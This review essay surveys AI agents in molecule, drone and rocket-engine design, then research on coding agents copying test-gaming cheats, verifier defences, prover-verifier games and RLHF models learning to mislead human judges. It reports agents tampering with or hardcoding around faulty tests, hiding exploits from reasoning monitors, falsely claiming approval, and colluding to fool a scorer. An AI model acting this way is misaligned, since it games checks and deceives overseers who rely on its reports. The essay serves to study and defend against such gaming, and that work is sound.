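Language-model agents already help design molecules, robots and rocket engines, sometimes successfully, but few of these systems give their agents different objectives. The clearest example of one that does is MAMO, which designs molecules, and its agents neither score their own work nor approve each other's. Most of the others divide the work among agents that share one objective, or use just one agent. There is much to learn from them about how to check an agent's engineering, but very little about whether agents with competing objectives would game each other's checks.

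### One agent for each property

*Expert-Inspired Multi-Agent Coordination for Multi-Objective Molecular Optimization* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents MAMO, a system of AI agents that tries to improve up to four properties of a molecule at once. Two of the properties are how well the molecule blocks GSK3β and JNK3, proteins linked to Alzheimer's disease. The other two are drug-likeness, which depends on features such as molecular weight, and ease of synthesis. Each property has an expert agent, a language model such as GPT-4o mini with its own instructions and chemistry software.

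A round has four steps.

1. Each expert reads a shared memory of earlier molecules, scores and strategies, and plans how to improve its own property.
2. It edits the molecule assigned to it, for example by replacing a ring of atoms.
3. A separate evaluation agent runs programs that score the new molecules on every property the task includes.
4. A scheduler uses the scores to assign each expert one molecule for the next round. No molecule goes to two experts at once.

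The scheduler gives priority to the molecules furthest from their targets. If a molecule scores 0.5 and 0.4 on two properties and both targets are 0.8, its gap is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. If two other molecules have gaps of 0.3 and 0.2, the three priorities are 50, 30 and 20 percent. The scheduler must also choose an expert for each molecule.

An expert can't veto a change that hurts the property it is responsible for. In one round of a published example, a new ring raised the JNK3 score from 0.22 to 0.32 but lowered drug-likeness from 0.90 to 0.80. Drug-likeness never recovered, although the final molecule blocked both proteins much better than the original.

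Zeng and colleagues compared methods by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores a set of molecules covers. If scores are measured from zero, a molecule that scores 0.8 on one objective and 0.5 on another covers an area of 0.4. Adding a molecule that scores 0.5 and 0.8 raises the total to 0.55, so a set scores higher when it contains a variety of good compromises.

With all four properties, MAMO scored 0.676, compared with 0.501 for a single GPT-4o mini agent and 0.517 for the next best method. On the easiest pair, drug-likeness and ease of synthesis, a conventional genetic algorithm did slightly better than MAMO (0.934 versus 0.928).

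They also removed parts of the system to see what mattered. The three-property task leaves out ease of synthesis.

| Arrangement | Three properties | Four properties |
|---|---|---|
| Full MAMO | 0.762 | 0.671 |
| Fixed order, starting with GSK3β | 0.760 | 0.501 |
| Fixed order, starting with drug-likeness | 0.572 | 0.510 |
| Experts that share nothing | 0.580 | 0.530 |

With three properties, a good fixed order worked as well as the scheduler, but the scheduler doesn't require anyone to know that order beforehand. With four properties, the scheduler did clearly better than the fixed orders, although Zeng and colleagues tried only 2 of the 24 possible orders, both with ease of synthesis last.

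The experts that shared nothing did only slightly better than the single agent in the main comparison, which scored 0.564 and 0.501 on the same tasks. Most of MAMO's gain therefore seems to come from sharing and scheduling rather than from specialization alone.

The properties may not conflict much, either. Across a sample of ordinary molecules, the strongest negative correlation was −0.22, between drug-likeness and JNK3, though the conflict could be sharper among the best molecules. And because separate programs compute the scores, an expert cannot exaggerate its needs as the aerodynamics agent did in the wing example.

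An expert could still exploit the programs. Statistical models predict how well a molecule blocks each protein, and a molecule can get a good prediction without working. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that agents may find molecules that score well but are unstable, toxic or hard to make.

### Learning agents and a quadrotor

An older experiment divided a design by variable instead of by objective. In *Modeling multidisciplinary design with multiagent learning*, Hulse, Tumer and colleagues (2019) simulated a team designing a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. Each agent was a simple learning program that controlled one choice, such as the motor or the twist of the propeller. The goal was to maximize profit from ten missions.

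Every agent learned from the result for the whole drone, so none had a private goal such as low weight. But agents that share a goal can still draw the wrong lesson from a shared score. Suppose two agents each choose part A or part B, with these results:

| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses A | 5 | −20 |
| Agent 1 chooses B | −100 | 10 |

If each agent averages the scores it has seen for each part, agent 1 prefers A (−7.5 versus −45) and agent 2 prefers B (−5 versus −47.5), so they choose parts that don't fit together. Hulse and colleagues instead had each agent remember the best score for each part, which leads both to choose B.

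Each agent also had a controller that learned how boldly to experiment. The controller was rewarded for improvements in the best results recorded by either its own agent or the whole team. Compared with random experimenting, the team reward eventually produced better drones, while the individual reward produced worse ones. This is some evidence that narrow rewards hurt a design whose parts depend on each other, but the individual reward was for an agent's own discoveries, not for an engineering goal that conflicted with another agent's.

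Agents that changed their parts at the same time kept improving the drone. But those that changed them at different times got stuck in single-block traps like the ones in the routing task, such as the pair of A parts in the table.

### Thirty robot designs

In *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design*, Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to choose the parts for a similar drone and for a small wheeled robot that follows a line. The catalogs allowed more than 77 billion combinations for the drone and 21 trillion for the wheeled robot.

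The parts are tightly coupled. In the study's drone model, the power needed to hover rises with weight to the power of 1.5. If the battery is 40 percent of the total weight, doubling its size makes the drone 40 percent heavier and raises the hovering power by about 66 percent, so flight time increases by only about 21 percent. The old motors may also be too weak for the heavier drone.

GPT-5.5 designed each robot five times for each of three goals: lowest cost, highest speed and largest payload. Of the 30 designs, 23 broke at least one constraint. The other seven couldn't be evaluated because the catalogs lacked a necessary figure. For example, many of the chosen motors had no listed continuous power, and a motor's peak power doesn't show what it can sustain.

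Wilhelm and colleagues propose that the language model instead write the equations, constraints and objectives, which an engineer reviews and corrects. A conventional solver then searches the catalogs for Pareto optimal designs. The finished design model had 34 constraints for the drone and 61 for the wheeled robot.

The solver's designs satisfy those constraints by construction, so the comparison with the 30 direct designs is partly circular. GPT-5.5 had the same requirements and catalogs, but not the solver or the finished constraints the researchers used to judge its designs. Some of those constraints reflect debatable assumptions. For instance, the drone model requires ten minutes of flight but counts only 80 percent of a battery's listed energy, so a battery that would last 11 minutes on its full listed energy is rated at 8.8 minutes and fails.

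Such assumptions can change which designs pass. An expert independently wrote a second model of the wheeled robot, and only 29 of its 69 best designs met all the constraints of the AI-assisted model. Only 7 of the AI-assisted model's 34 best designs met all the expert model's constraints. The main disagreement was over battery life. The expert model's designs still passed far more often than the designs GPT-5.5 chose directly, so unstated assumptions probably don't fully explain GPT-5.5's failure.

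Earlier drafts of the AI-assisted model were also unreliable. The first complete version produced 43 designs that were optimal by its own equations, but 19 of them broke the final version's constraints, and the other 24 were all worse than designs the final version found. A solver's guarantee covers only the model's equations, which may not describe the robot correctly, so the engineer's review is an essential part of the check.

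The language models also produced the direct designs without feedback from a solver or simulation. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), an agent proposes up to three designs per round, and programs build, simulate and score each one before the next round. This approach has worked on parts with more than a thousand adjustable dimensions, so the 30 failures don't show that language models can't propose designs themselves.

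Other results support leaving the search to conventional software. In *Agentic Optimization*, Mashak and Schrum (2026) had five language models choose and configure optimization algorithms for engineering problems. Three of the models beat every standard choice overall, sometimes by using the same algorithm with better settings.

### One agent for a rocket engine

*RocketAgent* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2026) puts one agent in charge of the whole plan for a small rocket engine. The engine burns kerosene and liquid oxygen and must produce 500 newtons of thrust. The agent chooses the next task, runs the appropriate software and interprets the results. Ordinary programs do the calculations and apply the numerical limits, and engineers approve major changes and the final design.

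The fuel cools the engine by flowing through channels in the engine wall before burning. The agent tried 74 cooling layouts at the mixture of oxygen and fuel that gives the best performance, but none met every limit. An engineer had already given permission to try a mixture with more fuel if this happened. The agent did so, recalculated everything that depended on the mixture, and found 8 acceptable layouts out of 70.

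A single agent was responsible for both the propulsion and cooling requirements. In a company, separate groups might have argued over that change, and each might have padded its numbers beforehand.

The agent then prepared versions with four and five fuel injectors. Each had to pass simulations of spray, combustion and oxygen flow, in that order, before a strength analysis. The flow through each injector could differ from the average by at most 5 percent. The five-injector version exceeded that limit, at 6.5 percent, and was rejected without a strength analysis. The four-injector version passed every check.

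Two of those passes came with caveats. The simulated thrust was 472 newtons, short of the required 500 but within the check's 10 percent tolerance. The spray check required the simulated angle to be within 5 percent of the predicted one. The difference was 3.5 percent using all ten measurements, but 5.1 percent without three that the software had flagged as ambiguous. He and colleagues report both figures and used the 3.5 percent figure for the check.

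RocketAgent also tracks which results depend on which decisions. This addresses a problem that car engineers had when they worked on door panels that the stylists had already changed. In a test, the software marked 24 files as out of date after a small change in the mixture. With the tracking off, it marked none and accepted an old geometry file for the strength analysis. These tests were scripted replays, so they show that the tracking software works but don't measure how reliably the agent behaves.

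During the design, a structural program reported a pass, but the agent noticed that it had combined one design's temperatures with another design's geometry. It corrected the mistake and repeated the calculation, though it could have accepted the pass. But this was one incident in one design project, and nobody has yet built and fired the engine.

### Ten passes out of ten

*DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) tested a similar division of work at GKN Aerospace, which makes jet engine parts. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had to prepare the loads for a strength analysis. It read the company's procedure and wrote a script that used the company's approved software, while an engineer supervised.

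The new data differed from the old in file format, units and the names of some points on the structure. The engine's manufacturer had also asked for a 4 percent increase in certain forces. An ordinary script would have stopped at the new file format, but wrong units or a missing increase could have gone unnoticed.

Two engineers completed the task with the agent and got the same result, though one delegated all of it and the other went step by step. The researchers then ran the agent ten more times on the same task, and all ten runs passed. A program compared the final loads with a reference that an expert had checked, and another copy of Opus 4.6 judged whether the script had handled all four changes.

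This is a good result for a narrow task. Ten passes still allow a fairly high failure rate, because an agent that succeeds only 74 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of passing ten times in a row (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the same calculation, showing a success rate of at least 99 percent would take 299 straight passes. The expert agreed with the AI judge on every run, but since there were no failures, this doesn't show whether the judge would have caught one.

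### Separate jobs and separate objectives

Several systems have more agents than RocketAgent or DUCTILE but no more objectives. *A Multidisciplinary Design and Optimization (MDO) Agent Driven by Large Language Models* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses four agents to propose, model, test and optimize a design. These are stages of one job, and no agent benefits if another's part gets worse. *Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) adds a critic that compares the finished design with the user's request and can send it back. The critic checks the other agents' work but shares their objective.

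*Engineering.ai* (2025) is organized more like an aircraft company, with agents for aerodynamics, acoustics, structures and optimization under a chief engineer. But calling an agent a structural engineer doesn't necessarily give it an incentive to protect the structure at the expense of the aerodynamics. An experiment on gaming between agents would need at least one agent that benefits when its own part scores well, and a check that depends partly on what that agent reports. MAMO gives its agents separate goals but has no such check.

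A shared objective doesn't prevent agents from gaming a simulator. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026), a language model guided a search for solar panel structures that would collect more energy. Some early designs scored extremely well because they had tiers floating in the air, and others because they exploited the coarse way the simulator handled light. The researchers had to keep inspecting the winning designs and rewriting the scoring program or the simulator.

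An agent may not need to be clever to pass a flawed test. *NeutronGym* (2026), a set of tasks in designing scientific instruments, reports attempts to pass its own tests without a language model. Four of the task designs had tests that could be passed this way.

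## How cheating on tests spreads through teams of coding agents

When a coding agent working alone cheats on a flawed test, the damage may be limited to that piece of code. In a team, other agents can read the code, see that it passed, and use the same trick.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that cheating also spreads through shared memory and written plans, although some models hardly copied it. Rejecting a cheat gives limited protection if other agents can still read it.

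### A test that correct code fails

Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the predictions and analysis before collecting the data. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked.

Every problem had one faulty test. Suppose a program should double a number, and its tests expect 2 for an input of 1, 6 for 3 and 11 for 5. Correct code returns 10 for the last input, so it fails that test. An agent can pass only by making an exception for 5 or by tampering with the tests. The instructions forbade both, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test.

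In most of the experiments, a program flagged suspected cheats, and an AI reader then confirmed or dismissed each one without knowing which version of the experiment it came from. About 80 percent of the agents, including all those in the first 14 experiments, ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

When agents worked alone, 7 percent of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 that worked on the same problem for three rounds. Each agent could open a shared record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. A program labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. The honest agents' code was correct but failed those tests, so the program rejected it.

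In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent of agents cheated. In later rounds, 94 percent of agents that saw an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison could mislead on its own, because agents may be more likely to cheat on some problems than on others, which would produce cheats in both the early and the late rounds. Vaid controlled for this by planting records so that agents saw different numbers of accepted cheats on the same problems. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent, and seeing three raised it to 100 percent. For GPT-4.1, an older model, seeing one raised the rate from 9 to 86 percent.

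### Permission and a working method

A sentence in the team's instructions caused the cheating in the first round, when agents had nothing to copy. It said that the system would accept any code that passed the tests agents could see. The table combines three of Vaid's experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna, and "notice" means that sentence.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated | Share |
|---|---|---|
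| Empty record, no notice | 4 of 68 | 6% |
| The notice, nothing to copy | 30 of 68 | 44% |
| A cheat with no label and no notice | 54 of 84 | 64% |
| A cheat labeled accepted, no notice | 68 of 84 | 81% |
| A cheat with no label, plus the notice | 74 of 84 | 88% |
| A cheat labeled accepted, plus the notice | 81 of 84 | 96% |

Agents seem to respond both to permission and to a method that works. The notice raised cheating from 6 to 44 percent without describing a method, and 64 percent of agents cheated after seeing the unlabeled cheat, which carried no approval. Vaid emphasizes permission, partly because agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, but these figures suggest that showing agents how to pass matters at least as much.

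Agents also copied a cheat more often when a real agent had written it (48 of 84 cases) than when the experimenters had (11 of 84). When Vaid showed agents working alone a working cheat as anonymous code, cheating rose only from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

Vaid measured the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, for signs of permission. On a scale where 0 was working alone and 1 was having explicit permission to cheat, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and an unlabeled one scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this is weak support.

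A note that the test was faulty cut copying from 86 to 44 percent for GPT-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. A note that the record only described what teammates had done made little difference to GPT-4.1, which still copied 80 percent of the time.

### A reviewer that rejected nearly every cheat

A more careful check than the visible tests can reject nearly all cheats, but agents that see those cheats may still cheat. In one experiment, Vaid replaced the automatic labels with the judgment of an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Each cheat then went into the record with the reviewer's label, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw one also cheated.

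That is 34 percent, about half the rate for an unlabeled cheat in the table, so the rejections probably helped. It is still about five times the rate for agents working alone. The reviewer made almost no mistakes, but a rejected cheat still showed the next agent how to pass a test that no honest code could pass.

Withdrawing an approval had a similar, partial effect. Vaid added one line to an accepted record, stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the agent responsible. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent.

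Agents could keep cheating even when the record no longer showed an accepted cheat. Among agents that had seen one on a first problem, 70 percent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, though its record was empty. The rate was 32 percent for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. Losing information in a handoff was a drawback in the bookkeeping experiments on chains of agents, but here the handoff removed most of the increase in cheating.

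### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far one cheat could spread. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and saw the latest code from six neighbors, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted correct code.

On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Cheating reached 34 percent of agents when the links were random and 26 percent when neighbors tended to share neighbors, but the experiment was too small to tell whether the difference was due to chance.

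The planted cheater can't have caused all of the early cheating, because it had only six neighbors, about 3 percent of the 191 agents that weren't planted. The rest probably arose because agents saw honest teammates fail, which can teach them that honest work doesn't pass. In another experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

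On the other problem in the network experiment, all 3,055 agents followed the rule and none copied the cheat. They made up a third of the agents in the experiment. Vaid's results show that one cheat can spread through a large network, but two problems are far too few to estimate how often this happens.

### Warnings before and after approval

Honest agents can reduce cheating by messaging their teammates. In one experiment, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing an unlabeled cheat, but only 18 of 84 did when an honest teammate posted a message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule. A message from the cheater recommending the cheat had no effect.

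Warnings against cheating reduced it, and two warnings worked better than one. With one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two. In the networks, cheating was at 12 percent after three rounds with warnings and 30 percent without them.

Warnings about a cheat were much less effective when the cheat was marked as accepted. After a warning about an unlabeled cheat, 20 percent of agents cheated, but 82 percent did after the same warning about an accepted one. A note that an honest agent placed above its own code in an accepted record barely reduced cheating (78 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 81 without the note).

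Vaid concludes that warnings need to arrive before the system accepts the work. These experiments varied the label, not the timing, but the advice is sensible because a late warning will often be about work that is already approved.

### Code, memory and plans

Vaid's agents faced tests they couldn't honestly pass, but Hu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used hard programming problems that had correct solutions. Their test program had known weaknesses that an agent could use to make it report a pass whether or not the agent's code worked. The researchers also ran the same tests with a stricter program, on which those tricks didn't work. They counted a submission as a cheat if it contained a known trick, passed the weak program and failed the strict one.

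The researchers first trained two small open models to cheat, by giving them documents describing the test program's weaknesses and then rewarding them for passing tests. The documents condemned exploiting these weaknesses as misaligned, but the models learned to do it anyway. Models trained with only the documents or only the rewards taught other agents almost nothing about cheating. Reading the cheating models' reasoning wouldn't have been a reliable check, since one model hid or disguised about 30 percent of its cheats in its reasoning and the other hid all of them.

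The researchers then paired the cheaters with 14 other models. The table gives the rates for some of those 14 when they worked with the more influential cheater.

| Model | Copied from code | Copied from shared memory | Cheated when following plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74% | 29% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 14% | 19% |
| Qwen3 235B | 25% | 16% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16% | 11% | 2% |
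| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | Under 1% | 0% | Not tested |

For the code column, each agent saw five of the cheater's passing submissions, all for other problems, so it could copy the trick but not an answer. In the memory test, both agents' submissions and results accumulated over 12 rounds. In the planning test, the cheater wrote instructions in ordinary language for another agent to carry out. The planning column counts a problem if the agent cheated in any of up to 16 attempts, so the columns aren't directly comparable.

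How often other agents copied a trick depended partly on its form. The cheater with more imitators put its trick in a separate file that looked like ordinary test code. The other usually submitted a bare command with no visible connection to the problem, and Claude Opus 4.7 copied that only 15 percent of the time.

A model that ignores a cheat at first may use it after failing. GPT-5.5 almost never copied the cheat on its first attempt. But when Hu and colleagues gave it the test results and let it try again, it cheated on 15 percent of the problems it had initially failed if it had seen three examples, and on 25 percent if it had seen ten.

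### When cheating grows from one agent to the next

In another experiment, Hu and colleagues removed the original cheater after the first exchange. A chain of six agents followed, each learning from the passing submissions of the one before. Cheating usually faded on the full set of problems because honest solutions diluted it, but on the hardest problems it sometimes persisted or grew.

They explain the difference with a propagation factor,

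R = kθ/u.

Here k is the number of examples each agent sees, θ is the chance that an agent cheats when exactly one of those examples is a cheat, and u is the chance that it passes without cheating when none of them are cheats.

Suppose a small share x of passing submissions are cheats. An agent that sees k passing submissions has about a kx chance of seeing a cheat, so it cheats with probability about kθx. It passes honestly with probability about u. Cheats therefore make up about kθx/u of its own passing submissions, which is R times the old share.

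If k = 5 and θ = 0.1, R is 1.25 when u = 0.4 and 0.625 when u = 0.8. Starting from 1 percent, the share of cheats after five agents would be about 3 percent in the first case and 0.1 percent in the second, even though the agents are equally willing to cheat in both. Errors in engineering groups that react to each other in turn also grow only when each round multiplies them by more than 1.

Hu and colleagues estimated R for the bare-command trick with Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems. R was below 1 when the copied cheats had no comments justifying them and 3.40 (margin of error 1.44 to 6.34) when they did. In the actual chains, later agents wrapped the trick in normal-looking code and defended it more persuasively, and the share of cheats rose sharply between the second agent and the third.

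They also tested the formula by mixing in correct solutions from elsewhere. It predicted that cheating would stop growing once these made up about 53 percent of the candidates for sharing. Cheating grew when none were added, persisted at 36 percent, and died out at 53 and 69 percent. This is good evidence for the dilution effect, although all these runs used the same model and the same trick.

The formula describes only the early spread of a rare cheat. If cheats are already common, they can keep spreading even when R is below 1. The formula also assumes that agents never cheat without an example. That was roughly true of Hu and colleagues' agents, but a third of Vaid's cheated with an empty record.

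### Verifiers and coordinators

Agents can also spread the effects of cheating without cheating themselves. Hu and colleagues had a coordinator assign each problem to one of four coding agents, one of which cheated, based on the agents' past submissions, test results, size and cost. Several of the models used as coordinators chose the cheater more often than they chose an honest version of the same agent. Some did so even without information about size or cost. The cheater had an excellent record on the weak test program. Giving it more work could also expose the other agents to more of its code.

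A coordinator that merged four agents' solutions into one was safer, as long as an honest agent's solution had passed the tests. When only the cheater's had passed, Claude Opus 4.7, as coordinator, submitted a cheat in 23 percent of cases with one trick and 43 percent with the other.

The researchers then asked agents to audit their own code, which reduced cheating for every model, but most still cheated sometimes. Separate verifier agents did better, blocking most cheats. When a verifier could return rejected work for another attempt, several models delivered no cheats or almost none.

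Most verifiers accepted more cheats when they were told that the code had passed the automated tests. This message resembles the acceptance label in Vaid's experiments, except that here it misled the verifier.

Even the strictest verifiers also rejected some correct solutions. This wastes work, and it can help cheating spread. If only accepted work reaches the next agent, the propagation factor becomes

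R × (share of cheats accepted) / (share of other passing work accepted).

Gemini 3.1 Pro had a measured R of 3.40. A verifier that accepts 10 percent of cheats and 80 percent of other work lowers R to about 0.43, so cheating dies out. If the verifier accepts 10 percent of cheats but only 25 percent of other work, R is 1.36 and cheating still grows, because too few honest examples get through to dilute the cheats.

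The formula also helps explain why Vaid's reviewer had so little effect even though it caught 171 of 172 cheats. In the formula, a verifier works by keeping rejected work away from the next agent, but Vaid's reviewer only labeled the cheats and left them in the record.

### Why the studies rank the models differently

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model copied such cheats much more often than it cheated alone. Hu and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats most of the time and GPT-5.5 almost never.

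Hu and colleagues point out that an agent may fail to copy a trick because its training makes it unwilling, or because it can't recognize the trick or carry it out. Vaid thinks inability is unlikely to explain Opus 5.5's results, because the model identified the faulty test every time. Differences in alignment training may partly explain how the models ranked, but Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and says the ranking may depend on the setting.

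The settings differed in ways that could matter. Vaid's instructions prohibited cheating and offered a way to stop. Hu and colleagues' agents weren't prohibited from cheating, and they read that the examples had passed the automated grader. Honest code always failed on Vaid's problems, but a capable agent could solve many of Hu and colleagues' problems honestly, which may be why GPT-5.5 turned to cheating mainly after it had failed.

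The Claude models were also different versions. Opus 5 copied code much less than Opus 4.7 in the same test (16 versus 74 percent), so some of the gap may reflect newer training.

A smaller test is consistent with this. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) ran Anthropic's coding tool 200 times on a small program that adds a 15 percent tax to prices. One test expected 116 for a price of 100, though the correct answer is 115. In some versions, the code already contained an exception for another price, with a comment marking it as approved. The tool never added a similar exception for 100.

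Only 80 of the runs had the old cheat in the code they were working on, and zero out of 80 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4 percent. The result agrees with Vaid's finding for Opus 5.5, but it has little bearing on the OpenAI models because all the runs used Claude models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

None of those 80 runs removed the old exception either. Their task was to fix a different failure, so leaving it wasn't misconduct, but the example remains for the next agent. Mawer considers this the more worrying result, and recommends deleting old cheats and fixing the rules for accepting work.

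### Keeping cheats out of the record

Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which the agents can't see. Hidden tests would catch many of the tricks in Hu and colleagues' study if the program running them didn't have the same weaknesses. They are less certain to catch code that makes an exception for a single input. Code that returns 116 for a price of 100 but is right for every other price would pass any hidden test that didn't use 100.

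*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several ways of detecting cheating by coding agents. An AI judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little, so it seems wise to review the code as well as run it.

Hidden tests must also be out of reach. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models hard problems in an environment where the answers couldn't leak. Nearly every model still tried to find them, for example by searching the project's history or looking for hidden tests elsewhere on the computer.

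*Do Coding Agents Deceive Us?* (2026) takes a different approach, proposing randomized tests that limit how well honest code can do, so that a score well above the limit suggests cheating. Suppose honest code has at best an 80 percent chance of passing each of 100 independent tests. Even the best honest code would usually score within about 8 points of 80, so a score of 95 would be strong evidence of cheating. This is useful for evaluating agents, but a team that needs working software would still have to check whether the code is correct.

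Reversing the approval of a cheat is better than leaving it in place, but 68 percent of Vaid's agents still copied a cheat after the reversal. Removing the code from the record would probably do more, since it removes the method as well as the permission. Vaid suggests this for future research but didn't test it. A team would also need to repair the faulty test, or the next honest agent would face the same choice between failing and cheating.

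Aerospace engineers pad their estimates partly because they expect others to cut them. A faulty test that nobody repairs puts similar pressure on honest agents to cheat. Among agents that watched six honest teammates fail, 14 percent cheated without having seen any cheating.

### Planted faults and real projects

Both studies set up conditions that favor cheating. Each of Vaid's problems had a test that honest code couldn't pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Hu and colleagues deliberately trained their cheaters and looked for only three known tricks. The results are strong evidence about what agents do after a cheat appears, but they can't show how often one appears in ordinary work.

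*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2 percent included a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2 percent included a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. These categories differ from cheating on tests, so the figures can't be compared directly with 7 or 33 percent. They do suggest that serious misbehavior is uncommon in normal use.

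Cheating rates may also be falling. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

Agents can also share cheats that nobody planted. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation but found a way to exchange messages, which they used to organize joint projects to fool the program that scored them.

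## Training an agent against the agent that checks it

The verifiers in Hu and colleagues' experiments reviewed other agents' code but did not learn from the cheats they missed. Some researchers instead train the checker and the agent together, so that the checker learns from the cheats it missed in the previous round.

Training an agent against its checker makes the check harder to satisfy superficially. In an early experiment with math problems, it also helped people judge a model's solutions, but it made the model somewhat less accurate. Nearly all of these methods rely on right answers the researchers already have, though, and a checker can't learn to look for something nobody asked for.

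### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, began by rewarding a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family only for correct answers to grade-school math problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew long and eventually became almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging solutions from less heavily trained models.

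A prover-verifier game trains two models. The *prover* writes solutions, and a much smaller *verifier* scores how convincing they are. Each round has three steps.

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover works on a separate set of problems in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns them for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
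3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training examples, then restart both models from their original state.

Suppose the prover writes four solutions in the helpful role, and the verifier scores them 6, 4, 1 and 1, for an average of 3. If the first is wrong and the second is right, their rewards are −3 and +1. In the sneaky role, the rewards would be +3 and −1. The two solutions below the average get −1 in either role, even if they are correct, so the helpful prover has to be both right and convincing to earn a positive reward.

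In its sneaky role, the prover gives the verifier convincing mistakes to train on. Once the verifier has trained on them, the same trick stops working and the prover has to find another. One early sneaky solution rambled about the meaning of the word "lemonade." A later one calculated the cost of painting some rooms in neat steps, but divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so its total included four gallons of paint instead of three.

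Kirchner and colleagues proved that an ideal version of this game reaches equilibrium only when the helpful prover's solutions are all correct and the verifier accepts them while rejecting every incorrect solution. The proof assumes a prover that can produce any solution, and it doesn't show that training will reach this equilibrium.

### Small verifiers and hurried people

To test the verifiers, the researchers trained new provers solely to deceive them. These provers generally needed more training to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. The verifier's size also affected training, which went well when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing budget but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover didn't get harder to fool, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size.

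If the helpful and sneaky roles write in different styles, a verifier can also learn to score the style and ignore the math. This may be why another reward rule, which put correctness ahead of persuasion, worked less well. A tiny program could always tell the two roles apart under that rule, while under the main rule it could do so almost perfectly by the end of the first round but hardly at all in the last.

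In the main human test, 75 people made about 16,000 judgments, with 45 seconds for each solution. They judged helpful solutions from later training rounds faster and more accurately. By the last round, they judged the trained prover's work as well as they had judged the original model's, although the trained prover solved many more problems. People had no part in the training, so solutions that a small model can check seem easier for people to check as well.

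However, people got worse at judging sneaky solutions from later rounds. This comes from a flawed pilot study, in which ten judges saw the rounds in order over a month and may have become tired or more practiced. If the result is right, the training also produced a prover that is better at fooling people, and a user would need to know which role the model was in.

The helpful prover achieved only about half the accuracy gain of a model trained purely for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60 percent for the helpful prover and 80 percent for the other model. They tried to avoid this loss, known as the legibility tax, by having one model learn to solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer.

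In Kim and Lee's experiment, the solver was right 57.0 percent of the time, the rewritten solutions 56.9 percent, and a single prover trained in the older way 22.3 percent. Rewriting the solutions therefore barely changed their accuracy, but Kim and Lee didn't test the solutions on people, so they haven't shown that people can check them.

### Training on approval alone

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, rewarded models for work that people would probably approve of. For questions about long passages, the reward came from models trained on human judgments. For programming, it came from passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

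New judges then had three minutes for each answer or ten minutes for each program. The table shows how their judgments changed after the models' training.

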